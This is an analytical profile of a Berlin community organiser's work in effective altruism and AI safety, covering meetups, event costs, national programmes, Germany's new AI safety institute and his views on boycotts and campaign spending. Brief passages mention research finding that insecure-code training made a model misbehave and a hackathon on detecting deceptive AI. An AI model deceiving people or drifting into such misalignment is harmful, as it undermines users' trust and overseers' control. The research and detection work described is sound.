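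Allgaier also suspects that organisers from different national cultures judge applicants differently. He knew of at least one person whom an American organiser had rejected but whom he thought the average German organiser would probably have accepted. He suggested that when CEA leans towards rejecting someone and German organisers lean towards accepting them, the Germans might decide for themselves while cooperating with CEA wherever possible. One case is little evidence of a cultural difference, and he gave no details that would let anyone check it.

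Local organisers may know an applicant better, and they have to deal with the consequences of the decision. But CEA may have reports from other countries that the organisers haven't seen, and it can't always share them. The proposal therefore works best for doubts about an applicant's experience or commitment, which both sides can judge from the same application. It is riskier for doubts about conduct. CEA's financial support for the conferences also limits how independently the organisers can overrule its advice.

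### Power differences between organisers and newcomers

Community builders often befriend people whose careers they help with, so they can misuse their influence without noticing they have it. In 2023 Severin Seehrich, the Berlin organiser who hosted the February meetup, described a rule from a company that runs courses in personal communication. The company's facilitators must wait one month after an evening event, or three months after a retreat, before pursuing a romance with a participant.

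Allgaier agreed about the risk but questioned the fixed period. He imagined an experienced organiser, Bob, who is attracted to Alice, a newcomer looking for a job. Bob may know people who could hire her. Even if he has no influence over her job prospects, Alice may think he does because he once mentioned knowing somebody influential, and she will then hesitate to turn him down. Allgaier asked whether a ban on flirting should instead last as long as the newcomer is vulnerable or there is a real or perceived power difference, which could be a week or forever.

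His version addresses the harm better because, as another commenter pointed out, a senior researcher's influence over a student doesn't end a month after a workshop. But Seehrich replied that Bob would have to judge for himself whether the difference had gone, just when he most wanted it to be gone. A fixed date is a crude substitute, but it doesn't depend on Bob's judgment.

Severin later roughly combined the two ideas in a personal rule. He would not pursue a romance with anyone below him in a community's institutional hierarchy for one month after something like a 90-minute workshop, or for three months after a retreat at which he had been a lead facilitator. The periods are fixed, so the rule does not fully address Allgaier's worry about influence that lasts for years. It also depends on Bob obeying it. A newcomer needs someone other than Bob to talk to, and by September 2023 EA Germany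 had appointed a contact person for such problems and was training teams to look after participants at events.

### Starting projects under the EA name

In 2026, Allgaier called for more initiative in community building, with a caveat about reputation. He said that anyone who plans to use the EA name for outreach or other public communication should at least inform CEA or a full-time, paid local community builder and ask what to consider, because a newcomer may overlook risks to other organisations or to the movement as a whole. If there are such risks, the person can still go ahead without the name, or first try the project on a small scale with people who will give honest feedback. He also warned against overestimating these risks.

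This advice encourages consultation but leaves the decision with the person who has the idea. EA Munich followed a similar process when it consulted CEA about a planned talk by the economist Robin Hanson, whose writing had caused offence. CEA's staff told the organisers that they saw no clear right answer and that either choice could be reasonable, according to *Some thoughts on the EA Munich Robin Hanson incident*. The organisers then voted to cancel the talk.

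People consult an adviser less freely when that adviser may also fund them. A volunteer who hopes for a grant next year may treat CEA's mild doubts as a veto and drop a project that CEA would not have minded. A paid organiser in the same city would be easier to ask, but Berlin's group does not have one.

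## AI safety organising in Berlin and his views on AI

Allgaier's current organising work is in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals nobody intended. *Beyond Tech Hype and Black Pills* (2026), an announcement by SCRIPTS, a research cluster at the Freie Universität Berlin, lists him as a co-founder of AI Safety Berlin, though it misspells his name as "Allgeier".

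He runs the network with several others. Guy, an AI researcher, hosted meetups with him in 2025, and Alex, Trevor and Julian have hosted lunches and coworking days. Their invitations include no job titles or information about whether anyone is paid. No written field-building strategy by Allgaier has been found, so the events are the best guide to his aims. No work of his in Austria or Switzerland has been found either.

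### How a newcomer joins in

The organisers send beginners to aisafety.berlin/learn, which has articles and videos on catastrophic risks from AI and what people can do about them. They recommend a quick look before attending a first event but do not require it.

The usual first event is an evening meetup, open to anyone interested. AI Safety Berlin's *SL5 Task Force*, the invitation to the meetup of 24 July 2025, calls it "a good starting point" for getting to know the community. Doors opened at 7:30 pm, and a talk with questions began at 7:45. At 8:30 anyone could make an announcement or pitch a topic, and people then split into small groups to discuss what interested them. The pitches show newcomers who works on what, which is hard to find out by chatting to whoever is nearest. At an earlier meetup, the hosts told guests they could skip the talk and arrive for the pitches.

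The talks assume some interest in AI safety but cover a wide range of topics. In March 2025 the group discussed members' own projects and a paper on "emergent misalignment", which had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated questions (AI Safety Berlin, *Berlin AI Safety Meetup March 2025*, 2025). In April, Markov, a researcher from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, sorted the ways AI could cause harm into deliberate misuse, technical misalignment with human values, and a gradual loss of human influence over important institutions (AI Safety Berlin, *Berlin AI Safety Meetup April 2025*, 2025). In July, Guy spoke about his work on a task force that designs protection for AI models against theft by the most capable attackers, a standard that the think tank RAND calls Security Level 5 (GuyP, *Berlin AI Safety Meetup*, 2025).

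People who want to come back during the day can join a lunch with free coworking. At a typical one, guests could work at a desk from ten to five, go to a nearby canteen at one, or do both (AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Machwerk*). They paid about €10 for lunch, and AI Safety Berlin covered the desks. The hosts offered to introduce newcomers to other members and invited people to bring their work or career plans for feedback. Some later lunches added a round of introductions and an afternoon talk. At one of them, Ben Balde of ControlAI presented his organisation's campaign to prevent human extinction from AI. The organisers said the campaign had the support of more than 100 British lawmakers and was expanding to Germany (AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI*).

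The network has held these days at three coworking spaces. At one of them, the Cambridge Innovation Center, it rents desks next to the Berlin branch of the Foresight Institute, which supports work on AI for science and safety, so guests may also meet researchers from outside the network. Frequent guests can ask about a regular desk. The network also hosted a local site for an international hackathon on AI manipulation from 9 to 11 January 2026. Participants could build tests for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, or tools to detect it, and compete for $2,000 in prizes (AI Safety Berlin's *AI Manipulation Hackathon*).

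The event platform Luma shows how many people "went" to a past event. This number probably counts everyone who registered, so actual attendance may be lower.

| Event | Date | People listed |
|---|---|---|
| Meetup with a talk by Markov | probably early 2025 | 43 |
| AI Futures Forum | June 2025 | 76 |
| Hackathon site | January 2026 | 23 |
| Lunches at two coworking spaces | undated | 9 to 22 |
| Discussion of Europe 2031 | after June 2026 | 206 |

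The lunches are a good size for conversation, and AI Safety Berlin lists nine people at the smallest. They resemble the neighbourhood lunches Allgaier proposed to effective altruists in March 2025, except that guests share a profession or an interest rather than a neighbourhood, and someone has already set the time and place.

For *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Techspace*, AI Safety Berlin's organisers offered to buy guests a day pass, which cost €29.75 with tax, and asked those who could afford it to buy their own. If all 15 people listed for that day had taken a sponsored pass, the total would have been about €446. A weekly event at that price would cost over €20,000 a year, so renting desks by the month may well be cheaper. Asking some guests to pay fits Allgaier's view that members could cover most of the cost of shared spaces. The invitations don't include a donor's name or a budget,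 so it is not known who pays for the desks or whether the network avoids the dependence on one funder that had bothered him at EA Germany.

The "matching tool" in his profile is equally unclear. He has organised one-to-one matching since his time in the national role, and the organisers of the AI Futures Forum promised to match participants by shared interests. The tool may have grown out of this work, but there is no public evidence of a connection.

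### Two larger events

AI Safety Berlin held the AI Futures Forum in June 2025 with BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for work on AI safety. Allgaier opened it with Al-Hussein from BlueDot. Participants gave talks of one to three minutes, then discussed technical safety, policy or building the field in small groups. After lunch they had almost four hours to propose their own sessions, much as at the unconference Allgaier had co-organised five years earlier. The two organisations also invited the older EA Berlin community.

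BlueDot Impact's *AI Futures Forum* sets out the case for holding such an event in Berlin. The organisers expected AI to transform the economy and society within two to five years (mid-2027 to mid-2030, counting from June 2025). They argued that this could go very well or very badly depending on what people do now, and that "AI Middle Power" countries like Germany need strong communities, as do San Francisco, Washington, London and Brussels. Two organisations stated this position jointly in an invitation, so it does not show Allgaier's own timeline.

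The argument depends on a community in Germany being able to affect decisions that companies and governments make elsewhere. It might do so through politics, since Germany has a great deal of weight in the European Union, or through research, since Germany has many engineers and scientists who could work on safety. These two aims can conflict. If a Berlin engineer takes a research job in London, the field gains a researcher, but Germany loses someone who understood the subject and could have advised a ministry. An organiser who cares mainly about the total amount of safety research should be glad to see people leave, while one who wants Germany to have its own expertise should try to keep some of them.

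The second event dealt directly with European power. *Europe 2031*, published on 11 June 2026, is a scenario of about 18,000 words in which Europe falls behind in AI. It urges governments to accept "ugly trade-offs" and build bargaining power instead of betting on expensive projects that might fail, according to Science|Business's *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. After the scenario's release, AI Safety Berlin and the Hertie AI Policy Initiative, a student group at the Hertie School in Berlin, invited two of its authors, Philip Fox and Maximilian Negele. The organisers planned for about 200 people, and Luma lists 206, nearly three times as many as at the AI Futures Forum.

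In AI Safety Berlin's *Getting European AI Right*, Allgaier and his co-host Shikhar asked guests to read at least the ten-minute summary beforehand. The authors answered questions for 45 minutes, partly so that guests could challenge the scenario's assumptions, and then joined discussion tables hosted by people working in AI safety and policy. That was a sensible use of the time, because critics have attacked those assumptions. Weiler (2026), in *Europe 2031*, summarises the scenario's argument as a call for heavy investment in data centres on European soil, so that the United States and China cannot coerce Europe by controlling access to advanced AI. She objects that this depends on assumptions the story never states. Readers can miss such gaps when the plot is plausible.

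More computing power might give Europe a say in how the world handles AI, but it might also add another competitor to the race, which is a further difficulty for a safety network. The invitation treated the scenario's warning as serious but did not endorse its remedy, and it included a promise to moderate the discussion so that people with different opinions could speak.

Allgaier has also represented the network at events run by other organisations. SCRIPTS listed him for a round table on 30 June 2026 about AI safety in liberal and authoritarian states, alongside a professor of Chinese politics, a cybersecurity lawyer and a journalist who covers China. No record of what he said there has been found.

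### A national programme and a government institute

When Allgaier held his national post, Germany had no comparable organisation for AI safety. Jessica Pu Wang, a mathematics graduate who had worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, started one in January 2026, called SAIGE (Safe AI Germany). SAIGE says it aims to redirect talented Germans who would otherwise go into ordinary industry jobs. It runs an "incubator" in which participants work on research projects with mentors, and a separate track for people in mid-career. It also helps start local groups, including ones in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg.

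SAIGE received 69 mentorship applications for its first cohort and accepted 22. These were apparently proposals from people who wanted to supervise a project, so the 32 per cent acceptance rate is weak evidence of how hard it is for a student to get in. Nearly 300 people registered for the launch event. Wang paid for all of this herself at first, and was the only full-time worker for six months.

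A city network and a training programme solve different parts of the problem. Someone in Berlin can go to a meetup without applying and meet a possible employer or collaborator that evening, and the organisers lose very little if that person never returns. A mentor can teach someone to do research over several months, which a conversation rarely does, but the programme only has room for a few people. Jonathan Mannhart, who organises a local group, wrote in support of SAIGE that there is often a gap between a reading group and connecting someone with the people who could help them change career. A national programme also reaches towns where too few people would come to a weekly lunch.

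SAIGE has a clearer test of success than AI Safety Berlin, so its failure would be easier to see. It counts participants who get a job or fellowship in AI safety, found a new organisation, or do unpaid work such as advising policymakers. SAIGE acknowledges in its fundraising appeal that participants may not be good enough for the leading laboratories and may return to ordinary technology jobs, in which case the money would have achieved almost nothing. AI Safety Berlin has published no test of this kind for its own work, though its organisers could ask guests a year later what they had gone on to do.

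The two bodies seem to be complementary so far. Trevor Lohrbeer, probably the Trevor who hosts lunches with Allgaier, supported SAIGE's appeal, arguing that Germany had several local groups but no national presence to connect them. This is a better start than effective altruism had in 2020, when Allgaier's post and the volunteer association claimed many of the same tasks. The two could still overlap, since SAIGE held its first in-person session in Berlin, at the Foresight Institute. SAIGE's *Talent Needs in AI Safety* lists 85 people, about twice as many as came to the meetup with Markov. If SAIGE keeps meeting in Berlin, both bodies will be inviting the same people.

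Dividing the work by language could be more useful. AI Safety Berlin writes its invitations in English, which suits an international city and a field whose research is mostly in English. Martin Milbradt, a community builder in Berlin, wanted more material and outreach in German. One difficulty, according to SAIGE, is that engineers tend to associate the German word *Sicherheit* with industrial safety or data protection and may expect dull compliance work, so it plans to start by talking to them about reliability and formal verification.

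On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute, and the government announced its start in Berlin on 31 August. According to Pralle, Frei and colleagues' *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026), it began as a "virtual" institution that uses the capacity of two existing agencies, with the Federal Office for Information Security covering security and the Federal Network Agency covering safety. The institute is to evaluate advanced models and advise the government but has no power to regulate. *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (invest-in.berlin, 2026) lists cyber risks and, increasingly, the loss of control over powerful systems among its first topics.

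Allgaier's network has worried about the second topic from the start. A public institute working on it could make the subject respectable to people who would never go to a meetup, and might also employ some of the people who do. This is speculative for now. Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) records that in late October the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or money. Pralle and colleagues note that the institute is supposed to pass security-relevant findings on to business and civil society, and a network that can fill a hall with 200 people in the same city would be an obvious audience. There is no sign that Allgaier had any part in the decision to create the institute.

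### AI companies and boycotts

Allgaier's personal opinions about AI are scattered over short comments, and most are about tactics. In one, he said he had followed the public messages of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for some time and thought that, unlike a safety researcher's, they did not express a consistent set of beliefs. Altman seemed to him to say whatever best served his goals at a given time and place. Allgaier granted that many chief executives do this, but thought Altman did it more than other OpenAI staff or the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He concluded that people should pay less attention to what such companies say and more to what they do.

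The advice is sound but incomplete. A company can easily express concern about risk, but it loses money if it delays a profitable product. However, Allgaier gave no examples, and his ranking of the executives is an impression. Specific statements also matter more than he allows. If a company promises to run a certain test before every release, outsiders can check whether it did and hold it to that promise.

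He was sceptical of a proposed boycott of ChatGPT and similar tools. He thought a large boycott highly unlikely because the tools give people such an advantage in some jobs and are so easy to use secretly. He guessed that at most 1 to 10 per cent of a population would take part, and that giving up the tools would make these people much less effective, including at AI safety work.

The second half of this argument is stronger, as an example shows. Suppose that 1,000 people use an AI tool, that 20 of them work on AI safety, and that 5 per cent of all users join a boycott. The people most worried about AI are the most likely to join, so the 50 who leave might include 15 of the 20 safety workers. Three quarters of the safety workers would then lose the tool's help, while the company would lose a twentieth of its customers.

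A boycott of a single company would avoid most of this loss, because people could switch to a competitor and keep nearly all the benefit. The company would still notice the lost revenue. Campaigners may also want publicity more than lost sales, and participation of a few per cent could be enough for that. Allgaier said his estimate of participation was a guess, and it applies to giving up AI tools altogether.

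### Stories and scenarios

On Manifund, Allgaier praised a musical whose makers were seeking funding. He had seen parts of it and was impressed by what they had done with about €3,000. He thought it filled an important gap, since rational arguments alone do not move most people and there were "barely" any stories yet, especially as musicals or videos. He hoped that Netflix might one day make a series of it. He also suggested that donors could cover the production's financial risk and get their money back if ticket sales were high enough, and that poorer visitors could pay less.

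People probably remember characters better than arguments. It is less certain that they then act, and people who buy tickets for a musical about a serious subject may already care about it. Stories also persuade people of false things. Weiler's objection to *Europe 2031* applies to any scenario, because a vivid sequence of events feels more likely than it is. At Allgaier's Berlin event, guests could question the authors after reading the story, which partly addressed this problem.

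He also posted a link on the EA Forum to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies build systems far more capable than humans within a few years. He first asked whether anyone minded, saying that readers there would be interested. The post is not evidence that he accepted the scenario's dates, since people can share a forecast because it deserves discussion. He does not seem to have published his own timeline.

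### The cost of a vote in New York

In June 2026 Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who favoured AI regulation, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress to Micah Lasher. Allgaier gave the result as 39 per cent to 35. He wrote that a super PAC opposed to AI regulation had spent $8 million against Bores, which had apparently prompted other PACs to spend $19 million supporting him. (A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on a campaign but may not give money to the candidate.) Allgaier calculated that this combined spending came to roughly $270 for each of the approximately 100,000 votes cast, and asked whether this changed anyone's view of donating to such candidates.

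The sum is correct for the figures he used:

($8 million + $19 million) ÷ 100,000 = $270

All three inputs are rounded. With 90,000 votes the result would be $300, and with 110,000 it would be about $245. The total also combines spending against Bores, which comes to $80 per vote cast, with spending for him, which comes to $190. He received about 35,000 votes, so his supporters spent about $540 for each one, not counting his own campaign's spending.

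These averages don't show what an additional vote would have cost. Bores lost by four percentage points, or about 4,000 votes, which would come to $1.08 million at $270 each. Winning those votes could have cost much more, because most of his voters would probably have supported him without seeing any advertisements, and early advertisements usually have more effect than later ones. Suppose the first $10 million spent for him brought in 10,000 votes and the next $9 million only 1,000. The last votes would then have cost $9,000 each, and 4,000 more would have cost at least $36 million, even though the average would still be $270.

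A donor would also have to consider how the other side responds. By Allgaier's account, $8 million on one side drew more than twice as much on the other, so a new donation may prompt more opposing spending. But the money may also have effects outside the district. Politicians elsewhere who are considering an AI bill will have noticed that an industry-friendly group was willing to spend $8 million against one candidate, and that others were willing to defend him. A per-vote calculation leaves out this effect, which may be what the larger donors cared about most.

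Allgaier made no recommendation. In another comment, he said a voter in the district had decided to support Bores after doing her own research and had campaigned a little among her friends and colleagues there.
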